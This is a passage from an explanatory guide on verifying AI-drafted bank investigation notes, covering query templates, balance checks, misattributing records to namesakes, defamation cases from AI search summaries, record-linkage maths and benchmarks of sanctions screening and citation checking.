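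For common figures, the bank can go further and stop the model from writing queries at all. Analysts write and test a fixed query for each figure, and the agent chooses one and fills in the account and dates. Rumiantsau and Fokeev describe a test by dbt Labs, another vendor, in which GPT-5.3-Codex's accuracy rose from 84.1% to 100% when software built the queries from approved definitions. Where such systems failed, they usually declined to answer, while models writing their own SQL confidently gave wrong numbers. Declining to answer is inconvenient, but a reviewer will notice that the case note is missing a total.

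The agent can still choose the wrong template, and the analysts can make mistakes when writing one. Abolfadl found that one of the queries behind KONTOGRAPH, which counted an account's earlier payments, returned 1 for accounts that had none. The query used a type of join that keeps an empty row for an account without payments, and it included that row in the count. In the Alder note, the same error could produce the statement "the company had made one cash deposit before March" when it had made none.

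The error had passed a code review, but automatic tests found it. One set of tests calculated each figure in two ways from randomly generated data and compared the results. Another set replaced all later transactions and checked that earlier figures stayed the same. A bank could run both kinds of test on its templates before agents use them.

### When the template's wording is false

KONTOGRAPH also had a fault in the text around its figures. The system drafts passages for suspicious activity reports from its explanations of high alert scores. Some explanations name the payments behind the score, but others name only a summary indicator.

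The software used the same sentence template for both. For an explanation based on an indicator, it produced "The alert rests on 0 related payment(s)", followed by a colon and an empty list. Abolfadl points out that this sentence asserted transaction evidence that did not exist, in a document meant for a regulator.

The number was right, since the explanation contained zero payments, and a program that recounted them would have approved the sentence. The mistake was in the fixed wording, which made sense only for alerts based on payments.

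Abolfadl corrected it by giving each type of explanation its own wording. The new text for indicators makes clear that it does not refer to any identified transaction and is not enough on its own to identify conduct to report. KONTOGRAPH ran on simulated payments, so the sentence never reached a real regulator. A bank can prevent similar faults by listing the evidence each template requires, such as at least one payment for a sentence about "related payments", and programming the software not to fill in the template when that evidence is missing.

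### A second query and the account balance

For figures that no template covers, a second query can reveal a disagreement about what the figure means. The second model should see the question but not the first query, or it may adopt the same approach. Mishra and colleagues used this method to check their reference answers. A second researcher wrote a query from the question and a plain description of the intended result, and the team revised or reclassified questions where the two disagreed. *LuthorSQL* did the same with AI agents, which wrote their own queries for 240 questions before seeing the reference answers. It removed 13 questions as a result of the checks.

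Asking a model to check the first query for mistakes is probably weaker. Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models reached only 75% accuracy at detecting semantic errors in SQL.

For sentence (a), a second model might count by booking date and get £110,200 instead of £118,400. Neither figure is necessarily wrong, but the difference shows that "from 3 to 28 March" needs a definition. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence, because both could overlook the reversal and return £118,400, especially if they come from the same developer.

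The account balance provides a check that doesn't depend on a model's reading of the question. The opening balance, plus everything the bank booked in, minus everything it booked out, must equal the closing balance. The next table applies this check to Alder, using invented figures for the rest of the account.

| | By booking date | Using the note's cash total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balance at the start of 3 March | £12,400 | £12,400 |
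| Cash deposits | +£110,200 | +£118,400 |
| Reversal of a deposit | −£9,600 | Not included |
| Wired to Meridian | −£99,000 | −£99,000 |
| Other receipts | +£21,500 | +£21,500 |
| Other payments | −£17,900 | −£17,900 |
| Balance at the end of 28 March | £17,600 | £35,400 |

The note's total gives a balance £17,800 too high. This gap is the reversed £9,600 plus the £8,200 that the bank booked on the Monday, so a reviewer who investigates it will find both complications.

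The check works best when software classifies the entries in advance. If the agent had put the reversal under "other payments", the gap would be only £8,200, and the reversed deposit would stay hidden in the cash total. Balances also can't be used to decide which total belongs in the note. The total that best fits the 90% rule, £108,800, doesn't match the ledger for the period either, because it includes the Saturday deposit. The bank should therefore require the agent to explain any gap rather than change its figure until the gap disappears.

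## How a genuine record ends up against the wrong person or company

A bank can test a total against the account balance, but it has no such test for sentence (c) of the Alder note: "The director, Daniel Okafor, was disqualified as a director in 2021." If Alder's director has a clean record and the register entry the agent cited belongs to another man with the same name, the note contains a misattribution.

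The ordinary checks would probably all pass. The entry exists in the case file as item ALDER-0412-E07, so the citation is valid. Any words the agent quotes from it match the stored text exactly. A support judge, a model that checks whether evidence supports a claim, would be given "Forename: Daniel. Surname: Okafor" and a start date of 14 June 2021, and would probably accept the sentence. The citation is also faithful if the agent wrote the sentence from that entry.

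Strictly speaking, the entry doesn't support the sentence, because it doesn't mention Alder. But the judge will probably detect this only if its list includes the identity link as a separate claim.

### Where the wrong match comes from

The simplest cause is a shared name. Chernakov and colleagues point out that a common name can match thousands of people. Extra details don't always help, because a father and son with the same name may also share an address.

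Transliteration creates more shared names. The Chinese names 张伟 and 章威 have no character in common, but both become Zhang Wei in Latin letters. Transliteration can also turn one Arabic name into Mohammed, Muhammad or Mohamed, so a search for one spelling may miss the customer's own records and return only a stranger's.

Companies have their own versions of the problem:

- **Parent and subsidiary.** A newspaper reports a fine against "Meridian". It may mean Meridian Supply FZE, its parent or another company in the group. A parent's fine can still matter to the bank, but the note has to make clear which company paid it.
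- **Reused names.** After a British company is dissolved, a new one can usually take its name. A 2012 article about tax fraud at "Alder Trading Ltd" could concern a company that closed years before the bank's customer existed. The company number would show the difference, but newspapers rarely print it.
- **Former directors.** Helen Marsh (also invented) left Alder's board in 2019, and a court convicted her of fraud in 2023. A news report still calls her "a director of Alder". The agent has found the right woman, but the note would wrongly connect her conviction to the company's current management.

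A search result can also mix facts about two people before it reaches the agent. Many search tools now put an AI-written summary above the links. If the summary combines one man's career with another man's convictions, the agent receives a single biography that doesn't show which facts belong to which man.

An early wrong match is probably the most dangerous route, because later steps make it look stronger. It could happen to the Alder agent like this:

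1. The agent searches the disqualification register for Daniel Okafor and picks the wrong man.
2. It copies his date of birth and his former company, Brightway Interiors Ltd, into its working notes as details of Alder's director.
3. It searches the news for "Daniel Okafor Brightway Interiors" and finds a report about unpaid creditors.
4. It finds a court judgment against a Daniel Okafor with the same date of birth.

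The note now cites three genuine records, which agree only because all three concern the same stranger. None mentions Alder, but a reviewer may take the agreement as confirmation. More searching would add more records about the stranger and make the case look even stronger. The software should therefore record where the agent got each identifying detail, so that a reviewer can tell a date of birth in the customer's file from one the agent found while searching.

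### Three cases from AI search summaries

Banks keep their investigation notes confidential, so the best-documented cases come from outside banking. These three concern AI Overviews, the summaries Google generates above its search results.

In September 2024, staff at Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, found an overview stating that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies, but not Wolf River Electric. In the complaint served with its *Summons* (2025), the company goes through the four sources that the overview cited.

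| Source cited | What it contained, according to Wolf River |
| --- | --- |
| *Star Tribune* article on hidden fees in solar sales | No report of an attorney general's lawsuit against Wolf River |
| Customer review on Angie's List | Nothing about such a lawsuit |
| Attorney general's publication, April 2022 | Ten solar-related parties to the lawsuit, and no mention of Wolf River |
| KROC News article, April 2022 | The names of the companies and lenders in the lawsuit, and no mention of Wolf River |

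Wolf River doesn't deny that the *Star Tribune* article mentioned it, so that article may be where the two stories became mixed. In other searches, one overview placed the company among solar lenders in a March 2024 lawsuit, although Wolf River doesn't lend money. Another implied that it was one of the companies behind settlements that had returned more than $300,000 to consumers.

Customers cancelled contracts with Wolf River after reading about a settlement that never happened, according to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025). One lost contract was worth $150,000, and Wolf River estimates its total damages at between $110 million and $210 million, according to *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors. In January 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to a Minnesota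 state court because Google had moved it to federal court too late. The judge did not decide whether Google defamed the company.

The second case has produced a ruling on the false statements themselves. In January 2026, someone searched for a Munich publisher's online shop together with the German word for "fraud scheme", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview answered "yes" and described subscription traps and bills for phone calls that were never made. Its first source was a law firm's warning about a different company. In its judgment of 28 May, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, found that the warning didn't refer to the publisher or its subsidiary, and that none of the linked pages connected them to the companies in question.

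The court banned Google from repeating most of the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. Google noted in June that the decision was not yet final, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). By the time of the judgment, new overviews warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

Google argued that readers could check the links themselves. The court replied that this doesn't excuse a false statement, and that the summaries would be much less useful if readers had to open every link. Banks face a similar trade-off when staff review an agent's notes, although the legal question is different.

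In the third case, an overview claimed that Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Nova Scotia, had convictions for sexual assault and for luring a child online, and that he was on Canada's sex offender registry. The Sipekne'katik First Nation cancelled his December 2025 concert because of these claims and later apologised publicly. According to iNFOnews.ca, MacIsaac said he had learned that the claims came from articles about a man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. Godin adds in *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation for Cape Breton fiddler* that the other man was from Newfoundland.

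MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million in February 2026. He dropped the case on 29 July, according to *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Ridder, 2026). The notice gave no reason, and no court tested his claims.

All three errors look easier to catch than the one in the Alder note. A program searching the cited pages for the publisher's name would have found nothing in the law firm's article. The same kind of search would have flagged two of Wolf River's four sources, and carefully comparing the claim with the text should have revealed the problem in the other two. If MacIsaac shared only a surname with the other man, searching for his full name would probably have caught that error too. In the Alder case, the full name is on the page, so these checks find nothing wrong.

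### How often agents cite the wrong company

*KYBench* (Ahn, Eber and Jagarlamudi, 2026) measures how well AI agents find adverse media about businesses. Taktile, which published the benchmark in April, sells decision software to financial companies and so has an interest in showing that such agents are ready to use.

The test covered 47 real businesses, from a small bistro with a clean record to companies with fraud convictions, sanctions or links to organised crime. Compliance experts marked which of nine categories of adverse media applied to each. Ahn and colleagues then ran eight models in 31 configurations, all using a search service that ranks official records above news coverage. An agent using ordinary web search might confuse companies more often.

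One measure scores how well the agent identified the right categories. GPT-5.2 Pro scored highest, at 90.3%, but it ran out of room on more than a fifth of complex cases unless the researchers limited its number of steps. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 87.7%. The setup mattered about as much as the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 77.9% to 87.7% when it planned its investigation in advance.

Another measure scores the quality of the evidence and includes a penalty for citing records about the wrong company:

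> score = 0.53 × overlap + 0.24 × coverage + 0.24 × discovery − 0.15 × wrong-entity cost

Overlap compares the agent's sources with those of the human experts. Coverage rewards the agent for visiting authoritative sources, and discovery rewards confirmed findings that the experts missed. The wrong-entity cost is the sum of the quality weights of all sources about another company, so a misattributed official record raises it more than a misattributed blog post. This weighting makes sense because a reader is more likely to believe the official record.

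In one case, a US Justice Department press release had a weight of 0.93 and a radio network's news article had a weight of 0.47. If they had been about the wrong company, the press release would have lowered the score for that business by about 0.14 and the article would have lowered it by about 0.07.

The penalty has little effect on the ranking, which uses the average score across all 47 businesses. One misattributed press release lowers that average by only 0.003. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 0.529 and Claude Haiku 4.5 second with 0.492, so Opus could have made this error on 12 more businesses and still come first. A bank should therefore ask for the number of wrong-entity errors as well as the overall score.

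Ahn and colleagues do give a breakdown of false positives, which are findings that the agent reported but shouldn't have.

| Type of false positive | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Invented source | 0% |
| Real evidence, but too old, too minor or still only an allegation | 69% |
| Evidence about the wrong entity | 1.5% |
| Not explained | About 29.5% |

The 1.5% is a share of the false positives, not of all findings or all businesses investigated. Ahn and colleagues don't report the number of false positives, so we can't calculate an error rate directly. They do report that 66.7% of GPT-5.2 Pro's findings were correct. If that were typical, a third of all findings would be false positives, and about one finding in 200 would concern the wrong entity. This estimate is shaky because the published figures are inconsistent. The same passage gives a recall of 43.8%, which, combined with the 66.7% in the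 benchmark's own formula, produces a category score of about 53%, not the published 90.3%.

The breakdown may also miss some errors because KYBench seems to count false positives by category. If a business has a real fraud conviction and the agent also cites another company's fraud case, "fraud" is still the right category, so the wrong record might not count as a false positive.

A set of 47 businesses is also too small to show much about namesakes. If 3% of a bank's business customers shared a name with a company that had a criminal record, a sample of this size would contain one or two of them on average. Personal names are harder still, because company registers usually refuse a name that another active company on the same register already has, but any number of men can be called Daniel Okafor. KYBench tested searches about businesses, so its 1.5% tells us little about how well an agent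 would search for Alder's director.

Some evidence favours the agents. Ahn and colleagues had a separate model grade reports by humans and agents, with the source of each report hidden. One of the four criteria was whether the findings concerned the right business and not a namesake. Agents averaged 14.60 out of 20 overall and the human experts 13.50, and the gap on this criterion was one of the two largest. People clearly confuse companies too, although the grading model may accept the same convincing namesakes as the agents.

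Ahn and colleagues recommend sending a case to a person only if the agent's confidence is below 70 out of 100. In their test, this applied to 6.7% of cases, equivalent to about three of the 47 businesses, and the results matched a full manual review. I would not rely on this rule for identity, because an agent that has found three consistent records about the wrong Daniel Okafor could still report high confidence. A bank should have someone check the identity behind every serious adverse finding, whatever the agent's confidence.

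### A question that any namesake passes

The adverse-media agent that Chernakov and colleagues built at the University of Luxembourg could count a page about someone else with the same name towards a person's risk score, because its identity check covers only the name. The agent retrieves the top ten search results for a person and asks a model three questions about each page: how confident it is, from 0 to 1, that the page "describes a person named [NAME]", how negative the description is, and how risky the person's activities are. The agent averages the answers to each question across the pages, and a final step turns the results into a risk score.

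The correct answer to the first question is 1 for a page about the disqualified Daniel Okafor, because that is his name. The operator can supply a date of birth or an employer for the web search, but the standard question covers only the name.

Averaging then combines the two men's scores. Suppose six of the ten pages describe Alder's director and score 0 for negativity, and four describe the other man and score 0.9. The average is 0.36, which indicates a moderately bad reputation that neither man has. The final step accounts for the model's confidence about identity, but that confidence would be high for all ten pages.

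The agent's good test results may not extend to people who are less prominent online. With three different models, people without known problems had average risk scores of 0.015 to 0.029, and people under US sanctions had averages of 0.73 to 0.863. The first group consisted of prolific computer scientists, whose own work probably fills the first page of results for their names. If a furniture wholesaler's director has a better-known namesake with a conviction, most of the ten pages may be about the namesake.

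People on regulators' watchlists averaged only 0.167 to 0.179, even though many had faced fines, bans or warnings. Chernakov and colleagues don't explain this. Some of the offences may have been minor, or the pages about them may have ranked too low. Some of the results may also have described other people with the same names, which would have hidden real problems.

Chernakov and colleagues acknowledge that their agent may confuse people who share a name, or fail to connect records that spell one person's name differently. They suggest adding details such as a date of birth, but expect some cases to remain ambiguous. The questions are stored in a settings file, so a bank could easily replace the first one. A better question would give the director's date of birth and his role at Alder, ask which of these details the page confirms or contradicts, and allow the answer "not enough information".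 The software should then leave pages with that answer out of the average and list them separately for a reviewer.

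## Showing that the customer and the person in the record are the same

Sentence (c) depends on the claim that the Daniel Okafor in item ALDER-0412-E07 is Alder's director. The bank should give this claim its own evidence item, showing how the details in the two records compare.

### Comparing two records field by field

Before the agent searches, the software lists the identifying details of the customer and its directors, using only the bank's file and official records that name the company. It stores the source of each detail. It can't add details that the agent later finds in records that don't mention Alder.

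The agent then looks for a unique identifier in both records. For a company, this could be the registration number, which stays the same when the company changes its name, or the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that works across borders. If the numbers match, the records normally describe the same person or company, unless someone mistyped a number. Item E07 has no such number for the disqualified man, so the agent has to compare the other fields.

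| Field | Alder's director | Disqualified man (E07) | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name | Daniel Okafor | Daniel Okafor | Agrees |
| Date of birth | May 1979 | 3 May 1979 | Month and year agree, day missing |
| Home address | Leeds | None in the item | Missing |
| Earlier companies | None on file | Brightway Interiors Ltd | Missing |

The director's day of birth is missing because the agent took the date from the company register. Data from that register now give only directors' month and year of birth, according to *Updates to the API* (2025), a notice from the company data supplier Kyckr.

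The verdict can be "same", "different" or "unresolved". Nothing conflicts here, but a matching name and birth month are weak evidence, so the agent should write "unresolved" and reword sentence (c): "A Daniel Okafor born in May 1979 was disqualified as a director in 2021. The name and birth month match Alder's director, but the bank has not confirmed that they are the same man." The item should also list evidence that could settle the question, such as the copy of the director's passport that the bank may have and the company register's list of Brightway's former directors.

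Sanctions authorities recommend a similar comparison. OFSI, the UK Treasury's sanctions office, distinguishes a "name match" from a "target match", in which all the listed information agrees. In one example from OFSI's *UK financial sanctions general guidance*, a customer shares a name with a North Korean official but is a retired teacher with a different date of birth, so this is only a name match. In another, the name and date of birth are similar but the address is different. OFSI calls this a potential target match because the person may be using a new alias. A different address is weaker evidence that they are two different people than a different date of birth, because people move.

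OFAC, the US sanctions office, cautions in *FAQ 5* (updated in September 2026) that an exact address match may not be enough by itself, because many businesses can register at one address. It also tells organisations to gather missing documents and to record the steps they took and the information they relied on.

### Match weights

In 1969 the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published a method for turning such a comparison into a number. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to a free record-linking program, explains it with three probabilities:

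- λ is the probability that two records match before anyone compares their fields.
- m is the probability of a result, such as "same date of birth", if the records belong to one person. It depends on how accurate the data are.
- u is the probability of that result if they belong to different people. It measures coincidence.

Each field contributes a match weight, and the weights add up:

> total weight = log₂(λ / (1 − λ)) + log₂(m₁ / u₁) + log₂(m₂ / u₂) + …
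>
> probability of a match = 2^(total weight) / (1 + 2^(total weight))

A weight of 1 doubles the odds of a match, and a weight of −1 halves them.

For sentence (c), suppose that 40 people are called Daniel Okafor and one of them is disqualified. If Alder's director is equally likely to be any of the 40, the name alone gives a probability of 1 in 40, or 2.5%, that he is the disqualified man. The starting weight is log₂(1/39), about −5.3. If the 40 births are spread evenly over 50 years, there are 600 possible birth months. The same man's birth month and year would certainly match (m = 1), and a different man's would match by chance once in 600 times (u = 1/600). A match therefore adds log₂(600), about 9.2, which brings the total weight to 3.9 and the probability to about 94%.

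The same result follows without logarithms. Each of the other 39 men has a 1 in 600 chance of sharing the birth month, so we expect about 0.065 false matches (39/600) alongside the one true match. The probability that a match is the true one is therefore 1/1.065, or about 94%.

This figure depends on assumptions that a bank can rarely check. The next table changes one at a time.

| Assumption changed | Probability |
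| --- | --- |
| None | 94% |
| 400 people share the name | 60% |
| All 40 were born within the same ten years, because the name was fashionable then | 75% |
| The shared month is January, and a quarter of all records have a January date | 84% |
| The disqualified man is a tenth as likely as each namesake to be a serving director | 61% |

The January problem arises because some records use 1 January when the real date is unknown, according to Splink. The last row matters most for this claim. A disqualified person may not act as a director without a court's permission, so Alder's Okafor being a serving director is some evidence that he is someone else.

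The calculation also assumes that the fields are independent, which may not hold for family members. Suppose the entry had no date of birth but gave the same home address as Alder's director. If a stranger had a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing that address, the probability that the director is the disqualified man would be 99.6%. But if the disqualified man has a son with the same name living at home, the address fits both of them equally well and the probability drops to about 50%. Anyone who didn't know about the son would still calculate 99.6%.

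A mistyped date can make one person look like two. Suppose the director's passport date is recorded as 21 May 1979, while the register gives 3 May. If 2% of records contain a wrong day, the probability that this is the same man is still about 24%. The agent should keep the verdict at "unresolved" until someone has checked the passport image again. If the image shows 3 May, the probability rises to about 99.8%.

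A total score can also hide conflicts between fields. In Splink's example, the forename, surname and email address count in favour of a match, and the date of birth and city count against it. The weights add up to about 9.5, which is equivalent to a match probability of 99.9%. A reviewer who saw only that percentage wouldn't know that the date of birth counted against the match, so the evidence item has to show the fields as well as any score.

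Fellegi and Sunter's rule, as *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) describes it, has two thresholds. Pairs above the upper one become links, pairs below the lower one become non-links, and people review the rest. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) sets out two kinds of error, linking records that don't match and failing to link records that do. The user chooses an acceptable rate for each, and the thresholds then keep the group for review as small as those rates allow. With an upper threshold of 99%, sentence (c) would stay unresolved based on the birth month alone but become "same" if the full date agreed.

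### How well models match records

*OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public test of this task on sanctions data. It has 755,540 pairs of records from 293 sources, and OpenSanctions' own analysts judged most of the pairs. One pair shows why names are not enough. Two men called Khalid Mehmood are both on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons, but they have different national ID numbers and different fathers. The rule-based program that OpenSanctions used in production gave them a match score of 0.98, close to the maximum.

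That program reached an F1 score of 91.3%, and the best model, GPT-4o, reached 99.0%. These scores make every method look better than it is, because 77% of the pairs are matches and a program that always answered "same" would score 87.0%. A bank learns more from seeing the two kinds of error separately. The rates below are derived from Smith and colleagues' published results.

| Method | Non-matching pairs wrongly accepted | Matching pairs missed |
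| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based program | 62% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 6% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3% | 8% |

OpenSanctions had set the program to catch nearly every possible match and leave the rest to analysts, which explains the 62%. The share of missed matches is probably understated for all four, because about 44% of the matching pairs are secondary records, such as a person's political post, that the database merged automatically after an analyst matched the people.

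The models in this test had instructions to look for conflicts and to answer "same" by default if they found none. That default is reasonable when most pairs are matches, but it would be wrong for a case note, because two records that share only the name Daniel Okafor would count as the same man if nothing in them conflicted. An agent that has searched for a common name should default to "unresolved".

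Many of the matches the models missed involved names in different alphabets. A person's name can also change when they emigrate. OpenSanctions' *More than a Technical Problem* (2025) gives the example of Mohammed Al-Fulan, who becomes Mike Fuller.

*Same Entity, Different Script* (Gopal, Patil et al., 2026) measured the effect of script alone. Models were given 601 pairs of names, each consisting of a person's name and their alias, birth name, pseudonym or nickname, and were asked in Marathi whether both names belonged to the same person. Qwen2.5-7B classified 35.1% of the pairs as the same person when the names were in Latin letters, and 8.5% when they were in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi and Marathi. In a smaller set in Malayalam, the figure was 5.3%. In every script, the model correctly classified more than 98% of the pairs that belonged to different people.

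Qwen's internal scores separated true pairs from false ones better than its yes-or-no answers did. In Malayalam, the scores ranked a true pair above a false one 92.5% of the time. Much of the problem was that its threshold for answering yes was too high. In Marathi, adding one constant to the score raised the average of its two accuracy rates from 52.5% to 87.9%. Converting the names to Latin letters by program did not reliably help. Gemma-2-2b had the opposite bias, and in Devanagari it accepted about three quarters of the pairs that belonged to different people. Both models are small and old by now, but a bank should still test its own model with true and false pairs in each script its customers use.

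### Companies that belong together under different names

If a newspaper reports a fine against Meridian Supply FZE's parent, the agent needs a different kind of evidence. It has to show that the fined company owns Meridian, and the two names may have nothing in common. In *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, Gupta (2026) built a test of 54,864 pairs from US government contracts, where suppliers declare their ultimate parent. The methods found nearly every link when the names were identical, but none found more than 4.7% of the links when the names shared no distinctive word, as with Aerojet Rocketdyne and its owner L3Harris.

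A better matching model would barely help, because systems that compare large files first select likely pairs and run the model only on those. Even when Gupta combined seven selection methods, 93.2% of these links were not among the selected pairs. An agent that searches only for "Meridian" would likewise miss a parent with another name. To find the parent, it has to look in an ownership register or a company filing, and the note should cite that source for the ownership claim.

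Ownership records also disagree with each other. Gupta compared two official channels for the same registrations on 248 companies and found that they named substantively different parents in 18.5% of cases. Some companies had changed hands between the two snapshots, some registrations lagged behind a takeover, and some were wrong. An ownership claim therefore needs a date as well as a source.

### A test on sanctions alerts

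Sanctions screening requires banks to decide, for large numbers of alerts, whether the customer is the person on the list. A first-level analyst compares the customer with the list entry and either closes the alert or escalates it to a second-level investigator. In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) tested whether open models, which a bank can run on its own computers, can do the first-level work.

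Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, built 12,200 synthetic customers around the UK and EU sanctions lists. Of these, 1,200 were listed people whose names were spelled in various ways, and half of them had a slightly wrong date of birth. The other 11,000 were innocent people, including namesakes born at least five years before or after the listed person, and people with the listed person's date of birth but a different, similar-looking surname. Name screening raised 7,383 alerts. A written policy allowed the models to close an alert only on clear evidence that the customer was a different person, meaning a conflicting date of birth or a truly different name. Small discrepancies, such as a swapped day and month, did not count as conflicts.

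Three models and three simple rules then decided whether to escalate each alert. The first rule escalated every alert, which missed nobody but sent 135.5 innocent customers per 1,000 to the second level. The second required an exact date of birth and missed about half of the listed people. The third applied the policy's date clause, and Huyut used it as the benchmark. The table covers alerts from ordinary spelling-based screening.

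| Method | Listed people not escalated | The same, without 21 faulty test customers | Innocent customers escalated per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date rule | 1.8% | 0% | 24.4 |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 1.9% | 1.9% | 16.9 |
| qwen3.8-flash-next | 2.2% | 2.2% | 7.0 |
| gemma-4-31b | 1.5% | 1.6% | 0.6 |

Before the experiment, Huyut registered a safety test that a model would pass if its miss rate was at most 2 percentage points worse than the date rule's, allowing for chance. All three models passed. But the date rule should not have missed anyone, because no listed person was supposed to have a conflicting date. Huyut traced its misses to a fault in the program that made the small date errors. When changing a digit gave an unusable day, the program put in the 18th, which moved some birthdays at the end of the month by ten days or more.

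Those 21 customers had real conflicts under the policy, so the date rule was right to close their alerts, but the test counted the closures as misses. The models escalated nearly all 21, against the policy, which made the models look as safe as the rule. Without these customers, the rule has no misses, the models are 1.6 to 2.2 points worse, the upper ends of the confidence intervals range from 2.5 to 3.2 points, and no model passes.

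The models stated correctly whether the dates matched in 98.3% to 98.5% of alerts, while a few lines of ordinary code make the same comparison without error. The models' advantage was in comparing names. The date rule had to escalate every customer who shared a listed person's birthday and had a similar surname, but gemma-4-31b cleared nearly all of them.

The models missed matches for different reasons. For deepseek-v4.1-flash, 18 of 21 misses came from treating a small date discrepancy as a conflict. gemma-4-31b mostly mistook typing errors and changes of word order for different names. The failure of qwen3.8-flash-next should worry a bank most. In 17 of its 24 misses, it judged the name to be a variant and the date to be compatible, but still closed the alert. A reviewer who checked its reasons against the records would have found them correct. The error shows only when the reasons are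 compared with the decision, which a program can easily do. The same check suits the Alder note, where a field table with no conflicts can't lead to the verdict "different".

Huyut proposes having code compare the dates and the model judge only the names, though the experiment did not test that combination. People should then review a sample of the closed alerts, because any true matches that were missed will be among them. The experiment used synthetic customers. It also ran the models with reasoning switched off, so a stronger model might do better.

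The screening step before the models missed far more listed people than the models did. It found every listed person when the name matched exactly, but only 69% of those whose Arabic names were spelled the Turkish way. Adding a method that compares names by learned similarity raised that share to 74%.

### What each mistake costs

In February 2023, a person under UK sanctions opened a Bank of Scotland account with a British passport. The passport spelled the name slightly differently from the sanctions list, using common variants in transliteration from Russian, and the bank's screening system raised no alert. The bank processed 24 payments totalling £77,383.39, according to OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026). OFSI imposed a £160,000 penalty, half of what it would have been if the bank had not reported itself.

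A separate check on politicians and other public figures did identify the customer two weeks later. A member of staff then wrongly concluded that both the UK and the EU had lifted their sanctions on the customer, when only the EU had. The account received another £75,000 before the bank restricted it. The bank had matched the customer to the right person but got the sanctions status wrong, so each claim needs its own citation.

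A wrong match causes the bank less measurable loss, and much of the harm falls on the customer. The bank may close an innocent person's account or name them in a suspicious activity report. The concert organisers harmed Ashley MacIsaac in a similar way by acting on another man's record. If the bank only escalates a doubtful match, it takes up an investigator's time.

These costs call for different thresholds for escalating a possible match and stating it as fact. Escalating makes sense when the probability of a match exceeds the cost of a needless check divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of a miss. If a check costs £50 and a miss costs £5,000 on average, the threshold is about 1%, so even the 2.5% from Daniel Okafor's name alone justifies a closer look. Stating the match as fact requires a much higher probability. Even at 94%, about one note in 16 would attribute another man's disqualification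 to a director, an error the bank can avoid by checking the passport first.

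## Checking citations by program before a person reads the note

Before a reviewer opens the Alder note, software can test each claim against the evidence it cites. Some tests have a definite answer, such as whether an identifier exists. Others depend on a model's interpretation of a text, which is sometimes wrong. The software should run the definite tests first, because they take little compute and any claim they settle is no longer exposed to model error.

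### Five checks in order

| Check | Errors it catches | Errors that still pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The identifier exists in this case file | Invented evidence, items from another customer's case | Any real item, even an irrelevant one |
| 2. Quoted words match the stored text | Misquoted words and figures | An exact quotation without the heading that changes its meaning |
| 3. Figures recompute from the stored rows | Wrong totals, counts and percentages | A correct total that uses the wrong definition |
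| 4. Names, dates and units agree with the cited fields | The wrong company in a group, a yearly amount given as monthly | Two people with the same name and few other details |
| 5. A support judge accepts the claim | Conclusions beyond the evidence, paraphrases that change the meaning | Plausible statements that the evidence doesn't make |

Suppose the agent cites the £20,000 overdraft limit as evidence for sentence (d), which is about the customer's expected cash. The onboarding form is in the case file and the figure appears on the cited line, so the first two checks pass. The third doesn't apply because there is nothing to calculate. The fourth fails because the cited field is a credit limit, not expected cash.

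For sentence (c), on the director's disqualification, the fourth check should also look up the evidence item that compares the two men called Daniel Okafor. That item's verdict is "unresolved", so the software should reject any wording that states the match as fact. A simple rule can do this without relying on a model's judgement.

A language model is a poor choice for the first check. *GhostCite* (2026) tested whether 13 models with online search could tell which of 100 academic references were valid. Half were valid, yet the models' average accuracy was only 38%. Academic references are harder to check than evidence items because no complete list of publications exists. A case file is a complete list of its evidence items, so one database lookup always shows whether a cited item exists.

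*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measured the effect of running a rule-based program before the model. It also used academic references, some genuine and some with invented or altered details. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 could call the program as a tool, it caught 99% of the bad references but also flagged 43% of the genuine ones. Running the program on every reference first, and sending the model only those the program couldn't settle, still caught 99% but flagged only 3.7% of the genuine references. Kim and colleagues call this performance an upper bound because they developed the program alongside the test.

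Much of the difference came from how the models used their tools. They tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned nothing, although each database covers only some publications. A bank's checker could make the same mistake if it marked a claim false after one empty search.

### Why finding the number is not enough

Matching a number by its value alone is as unreliable in the third check as it is when an agent looks for sources. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numerical claims from AI-written research papers by hand, using the result files of the agents that wrote them. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A search for the value alone accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

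Their alternative is a program that also compares the words around the number:

1. It finds every stored value that matches the number after rounding.
2. It scores each match by how many words the claim shares with the labels of the stored value.
3. It repeats the scoring with up to ten slightly different numbers, which are certainly wrong, and accepts the original only if it scores higher than all of them.

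In one paper, the value 0.1000 appeared 24 times in the agent's files. The closest match was a configuration setting, not the result the sentence described, so the program did not accept it.

The program was right in 78 of the 85 cases where it accepted a number. But it accepted only about a quarter of the claims, and most of the claims it didn't accept also had good sources (57% in one sample and 72% in another). The software should therefore show reviewers that a claim that fails this check is "not yet verified", not that it is false. Given the same evidence, Claude Opus 5.5 confirmed more of the good claims but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

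A bank has an easier task because its agent names the field or query behind each figure, so the software can check the figure against that one source. But the bank would have to change the program, which skips whole numbers and so would ignore the £118,400 in the Alder note.
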